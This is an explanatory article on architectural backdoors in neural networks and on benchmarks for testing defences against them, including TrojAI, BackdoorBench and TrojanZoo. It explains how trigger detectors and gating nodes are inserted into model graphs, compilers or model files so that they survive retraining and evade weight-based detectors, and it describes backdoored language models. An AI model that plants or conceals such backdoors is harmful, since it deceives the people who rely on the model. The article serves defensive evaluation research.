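# Benchmarks and Datasets for Testing Defences Against Architectural Backdoors

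## What an architectural backdoor is and how a defence is tested

An architectural backdoor is a hidden behaviour built into the structure of a neural network. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose in advance, called the trigger, it gives the attacker's answer or a useless one. Most research on backdoors concerns those hidden in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A user can remove a weight backdoor by discarding the weights and training again from random values, but an architectural backdoor can survive this because the structure is unchanged.

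*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the attack under this name and cited two slightly earlier attacks that also added parts to a network. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveyed later work for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Researchers compare the many proposed defences against backdoors on collections of backdoored and clean models. Childress and colleagues note that most public collections contain models backdoored through poisoned training data. A defence can score well on those models and still be useless against a backdoor built into the architecture.

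### A small classifier and its graph

*Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) gives the example of a network that decides whether a security camera's picture contains a person. Ring and Divyanshu work for HiddenLayer, a security company that sells a scanner for such attacks. The picture goes through three convolution layers, which respond to local patterns such as edges, and then through two fully connected layers, which turn those responses into scores for "person" and "not person". Between layers, the network also applies steps that have nothing to learn, such as pooling, which shrinks the picture.

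A computational graph represents this network as a set of operations (the nodes) and the data that passes between them (the edges). The file format ONNX stores models this way so that a network trained with one software framework can run under another. According to Microsoft's *Graphs and IR*, the learned weights are stored in the file as constants called initializers, and every node lists its inputs and outputs, so a reader can follow the data from the picture to the answer. Retraining can therefore change the weights without changing the graph, and someone can add a node without changing the existing weights.

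The clean camera model has a graph with a single path from input to output. In the backdoored version, extra branches from the input check whether the top left corner of the picture holds a red square. They end in a node that chooses between the network's own answer and a fixed "not person". Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 76.77% both before and after the change. With the red square in the corner, the backdoored model answered "not person" every time.

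### Data, weights or structure

An attacker could get the same result without changing the graph by tampering with the training pictures. For comparison, Ring and Divyanshu also did this. They added the red square to 30% of the pictures of people in their tuning data and changed the labels of those pictures to "not person", and the network learned to associate the square with that label. An attacker can also edit the weights of a trained network by hand.

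Someone who receives a model without its training data has two places to search for a backdoor, the weights and the computational graph. Surveys usually count the training data as a third place, which is sensible for tracing an attack but a little misleading for testing a finished model, because poisoned data does its damage through the weights.

The difference between a weight backdoor and an architectural one matters more if the user retrains the model. Bober-Irizar and colleagues distinguish a user who runs the model as supplied, one who fine-tunes it (continues training on new data), and one who keeps only the architecture and trains from scratch. The two kinds of backdoor can do equal harm when the user runs the model as supplied. Fine-tuning tends to weaken a weight backdoor and training from scratch removes it, but their architectural backdoor survived both.

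### The detector and the join

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) defines an architectural backdoor as one that "exists in an architecture definition of a neural network" and, when the trigger is present, biases the network towards behaviour the attacker chose. The paper splits the backdoor into a trigger detector, which computes a signal that depends on whether the trigger is present, and an aggregation function, which feeds that signal back into the rest of the network. In the camera model, the detector checks for a red square, and the aggregation function is the node that chooses between answers.

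The detector has to read a signal whose meaning the attacker can know without knowing the weights. This can be the raw input, the final output, where each position stands for a named class, or the output of a layer that will stay frozen. HiddenLayer demonstrated an output-based backdoor on ResNet, a common image classifier. The added nodes changed every "German shepherd" prediction to "Pomeranian" without any change to the image. The need for a signal with a known meaning helps defenders because it rules out most of the network's interior as a starting point for a backdoor.

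A short formula shows why resetting the weights need not help. Let f(x) be the clean network's output for an input x, and let d(x) be a perfect detector, equal to 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. One of the constructions that Langford and colleagues analyse amounts to

f\*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d(x)).

When the trigger is present, the output is all zeros, whatever f has learned. Resetting the weights gives every trainable parameter a new random value, but d has no trainable parameters, so the reset doesn't change it. Without the trigger, f\* and f are the same function, and training runs as it would on the clean network. The researchers checked this by training backdoored and clean networks from the same random seed, and the resulting weights were identical bit for bit.

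Not every architectural backdoor is permanent. The original design by Bober-Irizar and colleagues had an imperfect detector that produced a faint signal even on ordinary pictures, and it added that signal to a middle layer, so the later layers could respond to it. With some constructions, the network learned a matching function and subtracted it, which disabled the backdoor even though the detector itself had not changed. Testers therefore have to measure persistence, meaning how much of the attack remains after retraining or conversion, for each design.

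### How the signal travels

Langford and colleagues describe three routes from the detector to the point where the signal does its work.

A signal on a separate path bypasses the network's own computation and rejoins it later, as in the camera model. Nothing can corrupt the signal along the way, and the path shows up as an extra branch in a drawing of the graph. A signal on a shared path passes through the network's own layers along with the ordinary data. The attacker must design it to disturb nothing when the trigger is absent, and a targeted attack, aimed at a particular wrong answer, becomes hard to build. One shared-path version made the network more than a hundred times slower, while the median slowdown across all types was 5.4%. An interleaved path runs through some layers and around others, and uses several partial detectors that together form the complete one. The researchers expect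 this kind to be very difficult to find.

Two kinds of detector (built from operations alone, or with fixed constants), three routes and two goals (targeted or untargeted) give twelve types. Childress and colleagues present their own table of twelve categories as adapted from this list, but theirs sorts attacks largely by when and how the attacker gets in, with compiler attacks and tampered architecture searches as separate families. A collection that covered all twelve types on one list could miss most of those on the other.

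### Where an attacker can get in, and what a defender can see there

The simplest way to insert an architectural backdoor is through the model's source code. Langford and colleagues assume an attacker who can change only the file that defines the architecture. The victim downloads that file, trains on trusted data and exports the result to ONNX. The defender can in principle see all the added operations, which appear in both the code and the exported graph. In practice, the median addition was nine lines, in definitions that often run to hundreds or thousands, and reviewers frequently miss such additions. The viewing tool Netron draws the full graph, but Torchviz draws only components with parameters, which leaves out most architectural backdoors.

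An architectural backdoor can also come from automated architecture search, in which software tries many candidate structures and keeps the one that scores best. Pang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, replaced the usual score with a measure of how easily an attacker could later learn to fool the candidate. The search covered 15,625 possible candidates, all built from the same five standard options for a connection. The victim trains the winning design on clean data, and the attacker then trains a generator that produces a different trigger for each picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack succeeded on 81.51% of triggered pictures, compared with 59.73% for an ordinary ResNet18.

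In this attack, Pang and colleagues planted no detector, used no fixed trigger, and offered shortcuts only as a possible explanation of their results. The Turing survey simplifies the attack when it describes it as a search that selects architectures with a dormant shortcut, which a specific trigger pattern activates. A defender who inspects the selected architecture finds standard parts in an unusual arrangement, with no added component to remove. The same method also fooled a clean ResNet18 more than half the time, so the backdoored network differs from the clean one in degree. Anyone adding such models to a benchmark would have to decide how vulnerable a network must be to count as backdoored.

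A backdoor can also be added after training, when the model is compiled. A compiler translates a trained model into a form that runs fast on particular hardware, and an export tool converts it between file formats. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a trigger check during translation. Read strictly, the definition from Langford and colleagues excludes this attack because the architecture definition stays clean. The Turing survey includes it, which seems right for testing purposes because the added nodes function the same way no matter who put them there.

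Clifford and colleagues also mapped the steps in producing a model, and found 24 points where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. Their own backdoor first appears in the compiler's internal graph, so it is absent from the training data, the architecture code and the trained weights. If the compiler then turns the entire model into machine code, the graph disappears as well. When they decompiled a language model with this backdoor, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000, and they judged that a defender would need to know the precise attack beforehand to recognise it. Guessing the image trigger from outside the model is infeasible because the trigger has 300 bits of entropy, which leaves 2^300 possibilities even for a searcher who already knows its general style.

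Childress and colleagues recommend comparing the exported graph with a reference copy of the intended architecture. This check is sound if the reference predates the tampering, but it requires judgement because compilers legitimately merge, reorder and replace nodes, and the defender has to distinguish those changes from hostile ones.

An attacker may also edit the file of a finished model. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) inserted a bypass from input to output into compiled models of the kind that ship inside phone apps. The backdoor fired on 93.5% of triggered inputs, added less than two milliseconds of latency and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4%. The developer's data, code and training records would be unaffected. Comparing the edited file with the original would expose the change, but a user who has only the edited file can look for the backdoor only in its graph.

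DeepPayload also does not fit the definition neatly because its detector is a small neural network that the researchers trained beforehand and then attached. The attack changes the model's structure but depends on trained weights, so resetting every weight in the file would disable the detector too. This matters little to the attacker, since users of a finished phone app do not retrain its model, but it would matter much more in a benchmark that measured persistence.

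### The parts of a test

To test a defence, a researcher needs a set of models, labels for them, a rule about what the defender may use, a task and a score.

The benchmark should include clean models that match the backdoored ones in everything except the backdoor. If all the backdoored files came from one export tool and all the clean files from another, a detector could score perfectly by recognising the tool. The labels, or ground truth, mark which models are backdoored. For structural attacks, they should also mark which nodes belong to the backdoor. Whoever planted a trigger check can list its nodes, but no such list exists for the architectures that Pang and colleagues found by search.

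Which attacks a defence can catch depends on what the defender has access to. A defender may only be able to send inputs and read outputs, or may also have the weights, the graph, the source code, some clean sample data or a trusted reference copy. Clifford and colleagues reviewed the standard families of defence and found that most look for traces in the training process, the weights or the model's outward behaviour. Their compiler backdoor leaves no traces in those places, so more computing time would not have helped those methods detect it.

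A defence's task may be to detect whether a model is backdoored, locate the nodes responsible, or remove the backdoor. Success at one does not imply success at another. For example, Langford and colleagues tried a defence they call a weight sandbox, which wraps the suspect model in small trainable layers so that the trigger reaches it distorted. This disrupted their backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but it did not detect or locate them. The backdoors also remained in the graph, although nobody knew any longer how to make an input that would activate them.

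### The scores, on ten invented models

Suppose a researcher has ten image classifiers. Models A to D have backdoors that share one trigger and one target class, and E to J are clean. She runs each model on 1,000 ordinary pictures, then on 200 pictures that contain the trigger but whose true class is not the target class. A detector also gives each model a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

| Model | Truth | Ordinary pictures right (of 1,000) | Triggered pictures put in target class (of 200) | Suspicion score |
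|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | backdoored | 920 | 200 | 0.90 |
| B | backdoored | 910 | 190 | 0.70 |
| C | backdoored | 930 | 200 | 0.40 |
| D | backdoored | 900 | 170 | 0.20 |
| E | clean | 920 | 4 | 0.70 |
| F | clean | 930 | 2 | 0.30 |
| G | clean | 910 | 6 | 0.30 |
| H | clean | 920 | 4 | 0.20 |
| I | clean | 940 | 2 | 0.10 |
| J | clean | 900 | 6 | 0.10 |

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary pictures that a model gets right. Model A has a clean accuracy of 92%. The backdoored models average 91.5% and the clean ones 92.0%, a gap far too small to show which models are backdoored. Some researchers report this gap as the benign accuracy decrease.

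Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. It is 100% for A, 95% for B, 100% for C and 85% for D, an average of 95%. The clean models average 2%, because a few of their mistakes happen to match what the attacker wants. A defence that removes a backdoor should therefore bring ASR down to about 2%, not zero. This baseline can be much higher, as in Ring and Divyanshu's camera experiment, where the model with no backdoor scored 36.16% on their trigger measure.

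ASR also changes meaning between papers. Pang and colleagues measure the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to a chosen class. The attack of Bober-Irizar and colleagues has no chosen class and only makes the network fail, so they report accuracy with and without the trigger. In their first experiment, accuracy was 10.0% with the trigger and 80.2% without it. The attack succeeded completely, because guessing among ten classes also gives 10% accuracy. Expressed as a rate of wrong answers, the result would be 90%, which is lower than the 95% of the invented models even though the attack was no less successful.

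ASR and clean accuracy describe models. To evaluate the detector, the researcher picks a threshold, say 0.5, and flags every model that scores at or above it. That flags A, B and E. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models flagged, 2 of 4 or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of clean models flagged, 1 of 6 or about 17%. Both rates change with the threshold. At 0.4 the detector also catches C, with no new false positives. At 0.2 it catches all four backdoored models but also flags four of the six clean ones.

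AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Four backdoored and six clean models make 24 pairs. A scores higher than all 6 clean models. B scores higher than 5 and ties with E, for 5.5. C scores higher than 5. D scores higher than 2 and ties with H, for 2.5. The total is 19, so the AUC is 19/24, or about 0.79, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Even with this AUC, a user who could tolerate no false alarms would have to set the threshold above 0.70 and would catch only A.

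These figures don't depend on how common backdoors are, but the share of flagged models that are actually backdoored does. If ten out of 10,000 models were backdoored, the detector at threshold 0.5 would be expected to flag five of them, along with about 1,665 clean models.

A detector that uses only a model's weights will have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on a test set in which every backdoored model has a clean twin with bit-for-bit identical weights, as in the seeded training runs of Langford and colleagues. The detector must give both twins the same score, so the backdoored and clean groups have identical lists of scores. This is true however well the detector does on weight backdoors.

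## TrojAI, the US government challenge that left architectural backdoors out

TrojAI was a US government research programme that paid teams to build backdoor detectors and tested them on models the teams had not seen. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and, with several laboratories, made the models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 trained models, about half of them backdoored. It describes no architectural backdoor in any of them and gives a reason for leaving such backdoors out.

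TrojAI still deserves a close look because its organisers dealt with problems that anyone building a backdoor benchmark will meet, such as teams tuning a detector to the test. The Turing survey also wrongly describes one TrojAI round as a test of architectural backdoors.

### The rounds

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after an initial "round0". Each had one kind of task, a set of models and a leaderboard. The first four, from June 2020 to February 2021, used image classifiers. The next five used text models that judge the sentiment of a passage, pick out names or answer questions. Later rounds covered object detection, malware detection and software agents that move through small simulated worlds. Rounds with large language models began in April 2024. The smallest networks had a few small layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

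For a detection round, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set, which teams used to build their detectors. It kept the test set on its own machines and ran each team's software there, with no network connection. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could use the scores to keep adjusting a detector until it suited those particular test models. To check for this, NIST also withheld a third set, the holdout, and its staff decided when to run a detector on it.

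Reese and colleagues explain that NIST did not send the test models to the teams because people might have worked out the backdoors by hand, and the programme's goal was detectors that ran without human help.

The organisers deliberately shrank the training sets over time, though not steadily. The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 test models. By April 2021, a sentiment round had 48 for training and 480 for testing. A March 2024 round on network traffic had 384 training models, but one of the last language-model rounds had two. With hundreds of labelled examples, a team can train a classifier that recognises one round's backdoors and little else, but a buyer who receives a single suspicious model has no such examples.

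### How the evaluators made the models

The evaluators backdoored image classifiers by tampering with their training data. In the early rounds, each picture showed a traffic sign pasted onto a street scene, and some also had a coloured polygon that acted as the trigger. The evaluators changed the labels of the triggered pictures so that the network learned to mistake one kind of sign for another when the polygon was present. Where they could, they started every network from its own random weights, because networks fine-tuned from a common source have similar weights, and a detector can look for the backdoor in the small differences from that source.

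Some triggers worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour. The evaluators also put the polygon on signs of other classes and left those labels correct, so that the network would not learn to respond to the polygon alone. Another kind of trigger changed the colour of the whole picture, like an Instagram filter, which makes it hard to detect with methods that look for a small patch.

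In text, the trigger was a word or a phrase. One early version was too easy to find because the language model would complete its trigger phrase, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", when it saw the first word. In a later version, the model answered the user's question properly and then advertised a made-up product. The agents learned their backdoors through rewards. An agent that normally crossed a grid to reach a green square was rewarded for stepping into lava instead when the trigger was present.

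All these methods change the weights and leave the graph alone.

A badly trained classifier can look like a backdoored one, since both make the same mistake repeatedly. The evaluators therefore kept only accurate models and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised to fool an ordinary network. They also required the backdoors to work well. In the language-model round of April 2024, for example, every trigger needed an attack success rate (ASR) above 0.95. These rules and some overproduction left another 28,235 models unused in the rounds.

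### From cross-entropy to AUC

At first NIST ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability p of being backdoored. The penalty is −ln p if the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.693, and in the earlier rounds teams had to reach 0.345, about half of that.

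The penalty depends heavily on the detector's confidence. For a clean model, it is 2.3 for a score of 0.9, 4.6 for a score of 0.99, and infinite for a score of 1, yet a user who flags every model above 0.5 would make the same mistake in all three cases.

Suppose two detectors each score five backdoored models and five clean ones. The first gives every backdoored model a 0.55 probability of being backdoored and every clean one 0.45. It separates the two groups perfectly, so its AUC is 1, but its cross-entropy is 0.598 (lower is better). The second gives 0.95 to all five backdoored models and one clean model, and 0.05 to the other four clean models. Its AUC is only 0.90, but its cross-entropy is 0.346, so it easily beats the first detector on the original score despite separating the groups less well.

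This happened in practice. A detector from Indiana University Bloomington had an AUC of 0.71 in the August 2020 round, well above chance, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the penalty for always answering 0.5. Teams learned to clip their probabilities so that none reached 0 or 1, and spent a lot of time calibrating them. NIST eventually made AUC the main score, because the programme's main concern was whether a detector could tell the two groups apart.

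### Fidelity, the score for repairs

A buyer may not want to throw away an expensive model because a detector has flagged it. In 2024 the programme therefore added two rounds on mitigation, in which teams received models and tried to remove any backdoors. NIST scored the results with a measure called Fidelity:

Fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × [accuracy after / accuracy before].

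The first factor is the share of the attack that the defence removed, and the second is the share of clean accuracy that it kept. Suppose a defence lowers ASR from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.855. It has removed (0.95 − 0.19)/0.95 = 0.8 of the attack and kept 0.855/0.90 = 0.95 of the accuracy, so its Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. For large language models, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, replaces accuracy. For clean models, NIST sets the first factor to 1, so Fidelity depends only on how much accuracy the defence kept.

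A defence that removed the whole attack but lost 24% of the accuracy would also score 0.76, and many users would find that model much less useful. Even complete removal scores slightly below 1, because ASR falls to the clean models' baseline, not zero. With a baseline of 0.02 and a starting ASR of 0.95, the first factor is at most about 0.98.

The rule for clean models has a bigger effect. Someone who returned every model unchanged would score 1 on the clean models and 0 on the backdoored ones. In the language-model round of October 2024, the leaderboard averages imply that nine of the 21 test models were clean, so returning them all unchanged would have scored about 0.43. The best entry that Reese and colleagues show scored 0.52. NIST's own template submission scored 0.45, and four of the six other entries scored lower than the template.

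Repairs went better with images. The research institute SRI International trained a network to correct a suspect classifier's internal activations, and it scored 0.94 in the June 2024 round, compared with 0.52 for simply pruning weights. (One table in the final report has 0.97 instead of 0.94, but 0.94 is the figure that fits the table's other columns.)

Fidelity would work for architectural backdoors without change, because it requires only the model's behaviour before and after the repair. It would not show whether the added nodes were still in the graph, or whether the attack would return after retraining.

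### What the detectors achieved

Two types of detector dominated the programme, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion works backwards from a model's behaviour to find an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. Weight analysis examines the model's weights and does not need to run it. The International Computer Science Institute's version calculated statistics of each layer's weights, such as their mean, largest value and eigenvalues, then trained an ordinary classifier to use them to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

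Reese and colleagues report these results for rounds 12 to 18:

| Round | Task | Public training models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Malware detection (PDF files) | 120 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 14 | Agent in a lava world | 238 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 15 | Question answering | 120 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 16 | Agent in a randomised lava world | 222 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
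| 17 | Malware detection (Android apps) | 120 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 18 | Malware detection (network traffic) | 48 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

Five of the seven AUCs are 0.95 or higher, which is impressive for a method that never runs the model on an input. The weak results came from object detection and from the round with the fewest training models, where the cross-entropy was worse than always predicting 0.5. In a separate test with a fixed dataset and trigger type, detection became less accurate as models grew. The researchers think larger networks have more places to hide a backdoor, but they caution that larger networks also produce more features and so need more training examples.

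These AUCs don't measure how well weight analysis would detect architectural backdoors, since it can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one with the same weights. Trigger inversion looks more promising in principle, because it starts from the model's behaviour and doesn't depend on where the backdoor is. On object detection in round 13, it reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for weight statistics. But it assumes a small, consistent trigger, and an attacker who designs the trigger check by hand doesn't need to use one. TrojAI also had no architectural backdoors to test it on.

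The evaluators also looked for overfitting, in which a detector learns the quirks of its training models instead of what backdoors have in common. They compared the scores of round 4 detectors on that round's training, test and holdout sets. Detectors often scored better on the training set than on the other two. One team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, made three submissions that did very well on the training models and poorly on the rest. Its next submission did worse on the training models but better on the others, and it met the programme's performance threshold. Test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores, so the teams don't seem to have overfitted to the test set through repeated submissions.

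A second experiment tested detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on each other's rounds. The ARM-UCSD team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 and poorly on the other two. The Perspecta-PurdueRutgers team's detectors generalised better with each round, but even its round 3 submissions failed to generalise to round 4. All three rounds used image classifiers with backdoors from poisoned training data. Detectors sometimes failed to generalise even between these similar rounds, so there is little reason to expect them to generalise to backdoors in another part of the model.

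Reese and colleagues also conclude that many detectors are robust to "model architecture". They mean that it often made little difference which standard network the detector examined. Nobody had tampered with the structure of those networks, so the conclusion does not cover architectural backdoors. There were also exceptions. In round 15, the better detectors correctly judged 94% of models built on MobileBERT, a compact language network, but 78% of models of the other two types.

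Because TrojAI required backdoors to work well, its tests also missed that some detectors can do poorly on less effective ones. In the April 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams had an AUC of 1.0 on the 12 test models. When the evaluators tried them on 12 backdoored models that had missed the 0.95 threshold for ASR, results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing. In round 15, by contrast, a similar change lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

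A perfect score on a dozen models was weak evidence. If six of them were backdoored, a method that catches only 61% of backdoored models on average would still catch all six about one time in twenty.

### The reason for leaving architectural backdoors out

Reese and colleagues accept that an attacker can hide behaviour in a model's structure, but argue that a buyer can discover it more easily than a backdoor in the weights. TrojAI was designed for situations where the buyer receives the whole model from an outside developer and can inspect its network definition. Because well-known published architectures are common, the developer would have to justify any departure from them. Reese and colleagues call this check "a relatively straightforward process" and say the programme aimed to concentrate on backdoors that inspection would not reveal.

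The argument is good if the buyer has a trusted reference design, such as a clean copy of the network named in the contract. A program can then compare the two networks' graphs node by node, and the buyer doesn't need to know anything about the trigger.

Comparing a delivered model with a reference architecture is a weaker defence when there is no single reference. Langford and colleagues note that published versions of ResNet-18 differ from one another, even though it is among the best-known image classifiers. A buyer who compares a delivered ResNet-18 with one published version may find harmless differences, and an attacker can pass off a malicious difference as another variation.

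Some TrojAI models were not based on well-known architectures. The PDF malware detectors, for example, were plain networks with two to seven layers and one of three activation functions. A buyer could read the whole definition of such a network, so inspection might well succeed without a reference copy. Inspection is harder for a large custom network, which has neither a reference copy nor a short definition.

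The check also covers only the definition that the developer hands over, and Clifford and colleagues showed that a compiler can add a backdoor afterwards. The architectures Pang and colleagues found by automated search contain only standard parts.

A more basic problem is that TrojAI never tested inspection. NIST kept the test models away from the teams partly so that nobody could find backdoors by hand, yet the case for excluding architectural backdoors assumes that a buyer would inspect the structure and recognise what is wrong. Human reviewers often miss such additions. Comparing graphs automatically would have suited the programme's format, and one round with and without a reference copy could have shown how far the argument holds. In their review of earlier research, Reese and colleagues themselves call architectural backdoors "less common but highly insidious", which fits poorly with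 the claim that a routine check on delivery would catch them.

Excluding architectural backdoors was a defensible way to limit a programme that already covered images, text, malware and simulated agents. But it means that a high TrojAI score is no evidence that a defence can find a backdoor in the graph.

### What round 15 contained

Childress and colleagues describe one round differently. They list round 15, which they date to 2024, among real-world incidents and call it the first round to move from input-patch triggers to "graph-level structural Trojans". If this were right, researchers would already have a government-made test set for architectural backdoors.

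The primary documents show otherwise. The fifteenth round after round0 in the list from NIST is "nlp-question-answering-aug2023", a language task from August 2023. Reese and colleagues also identify round 15 as question answering. It had 120 training models and 240 test models of three standard types, and no holdout set. To enter the round, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 both on clean data and on data with the trigger. (The score was F1, a measure of how well the answers match the expected ones.)

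A numbering error doesn't seem to explain the mistake. The final report uses "round 19" for two different rounds, but its references to round 15 agree with each other and with NIST's list. The rounds just before and after round 15 used agents in lava worlds, so they don't fit the survey's description either.

The detection results also suggest that the backdoors were not architectural. Weight statistics alone gave an AUC of 0.95 on round 15. If the backdoors had been extra branches in the graph, attached to networks with cleanly trained weights, those statistics should have been little help in detecting them.

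One phrase in the final report conflicts with Reese and colleagues' explanation of why they left architectural backdoors out. Their list of lessons learned includes "even architectural modifications" among the kinds of trigger the programme tried to understand. None of the datasets they describe includes such a trigger. The phrase also cannot be the source of the survey's error, because the survey appeared in July 2025, six months before the final report.

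## BackdoorBench, TrojanZoo and other academic benchmarks

Academic researchers have also built backdoor test suites. Most publish the code for their attacks, so anyone can repeat an attack, adapt it to a particular defence or add a new one, which TrojAI's sealed test sets did not allow.

Three suites describe their attacks in enough detail to sort each attack by what the attacker alters. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests many attacks against many defences for image classifiers. *TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents an older platform for the same purpose, and its first author, Ren Pang, later led the work on backdoors from architecture search. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a competition held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2022.

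Together the three benchmarks list 30 attacks, a few of them more than once. Only one attack changes the network's structure. It adds a module that recognises the trigger, but the module is a trained network, so even this attack is not strictly an architectural backdoor.

| What the attacker alters | BackdoorBench (20) | TrojanZoo (8) | NeurIPS 2022 (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 12: BadNets, Blended, LC, SIG, LF, SSBA, CTRL, FTrojan, ReFool, Adap-Blend, TaCT, BELT | 3: BadNet, Reflection-Backdoor, Targeted-Backdoor | 0 |
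| Training procedure, usually along with the data | 8: Blind, BppAttack, TrojanNN, LIRA, Input-aware, WaNet, PoisonInk, Marksman | 4: TrojanNN, Latent Backdoor, ABE, IMC | 2: patch, blended |
| Trained weights, edited directly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structure | 0 | 1: ESB | 0 |

The BackdoorBench column uses Wu and colleagues' labels. They put Marksman under both data poisoning and control of training, and it appears here under training. The other two columns follow the papers' descriptions of each attack. The attacks in the first two rows also change the weights, but only through training.

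### BackdoorBench

BackdoorBench began in 2022 with eight attacks and nine defences, and by 2024 it had 20 attacks and 32 defences. It tests them on four network architectures (PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and a vision transformer) and four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes).

Wu and colleagues report 11,492 attack-defence pairs, using 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences on four networks and four datasets, with five poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10% of the training pictures. The full grid would have 12 × 16 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 15,360 pairs, so about a quarter are missing. This may be partly because some defences don't run on every network. Three rely on batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales data using averages over many pictures, and neither ConvNeXt nor the vision transformer has such layers.

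The BackdoorBench code repository now lists 16 attacks and 28 defences, fewer than the paper does. Adap-Blend, TaCT, BELT and Marksman are absent. The repository has eight network designs, compared with four in the paper, but no structural attack.

To test a defence, a user first runs an attack, which trains a backdoored model and saves it with the poisoned pictures, and then runs the defence on the saved result. Ready-made models are also available for download. Of the 32 defences, five screen the data before training, three change how training proceeds, 18 work on a trained model, and six act while the model is in use. Many of those that repair a trained model also receive a small set of clean pictures. The eight that act before or during training look for poisoned examples, so they would have nothing to find if the attacker had changed only the architecture.

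The basic scores are clean accuracy, ASR and robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered pictures that the model still puts in their true class. A combined score, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), is

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

The repair that scored 0.76 on TrojAI's Fidelity measure lowered ASR from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.855. These drops of 0.76 and 0.045 give a DER of (0.76 − 0.045 + 1)/2, or about 0.86. A defence that does nothing to a backdoored model has a Fidelity of 0 but a DER of 0.5, so a DER slightly above 0.5 is a poor result.

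Another combined score, the robust improvement rate, has the same form but replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in robust accuracy. It would suit attacks without a target class. In the first experiment by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, the trigger cut accuracy from 80.2% to 10.0%. A repair that fully restored accuracy on triggered images without lowering it on clean ones would score (0.702 + 1)/2, or about 0.85.

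Like Fidelity, all these scores would work for architectural backdoors without change.

Many of BackdoorBench's findings are about the poisoning ratio, which has no counterpart in an architectural attack. For example, Wu and colleagues found that heavier poisoning can make a backdoor easier to remove. The ABL defence sets aside 500 suspicious training images. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, none of the 500 was poisoned when the attacker had altered 5% of the training set, but all of them were at 10%. This helps in choosing a data defence but doesn't indicate whether a defence would work against an added branch.

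Childress and colleagues credit BackdoorBench with "a few gating-op tests" and, in another table, with "basic single-layer structural triggers". A gating operation is a node that chooses between paths, like the one in the backdoored camera model. Neither the 2024 paper nor the repository lists any such attack. The mistake may come from the term "structure modification", which Wu and colleagues use for defences that repair a model by pruning neurons or adding new ones.

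### The added module in TrojanZoo

TrojanZoo has eight attacks and 14 defences. For each attack and setting, Pang and colleagues made ten backdoored models and tested each on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images.

The attack that changes the structure is called ESB in the paper and TrojanNet in the code. Tang, Du and colleagues introduced it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). It inserts a tiny module into a trained network without changing the network's own parameters. When the module detects the trigger, it overrides the network's prediction. Pang and colleagues rate ESB as the only one of the eight attacks that can modify the architecture.

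The Turing survey is therefore wrong to say that TrojanZoo has no structural attacks, though it would be right to say that TrojanZoo has no architectural backdoors under a strict definition. TrojanZoo's code documentation describes the module as a small trained network, so resetting every weight in the combined model would disable it, as it would the detector in DeepPayload.

The survey also says that TrojanZoo provides "graph-level ground truth for CNNs and Transformers". Pang and colleagues use a map of the pixels that the trigger covers as ground truth and compare it with the map that a defence recovers. They don't score whether a defence finds the right nodes, and their main experiments use only convolutional networks (CNNs). Node labels for ESB would be easy to produce, since the software adds the module as a separate piece.

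TrojanZoo uses different metrics for different types of defence, and some familiar metric names have other meanings there. For defences that filter inputs, the true positive rate is the share of images with a trigger that the defence catches, not the share of backdoored models. "AUC" measures how well an attack trades clean accuracy for success, and is unrelated to ranking models by how suspicious they look.

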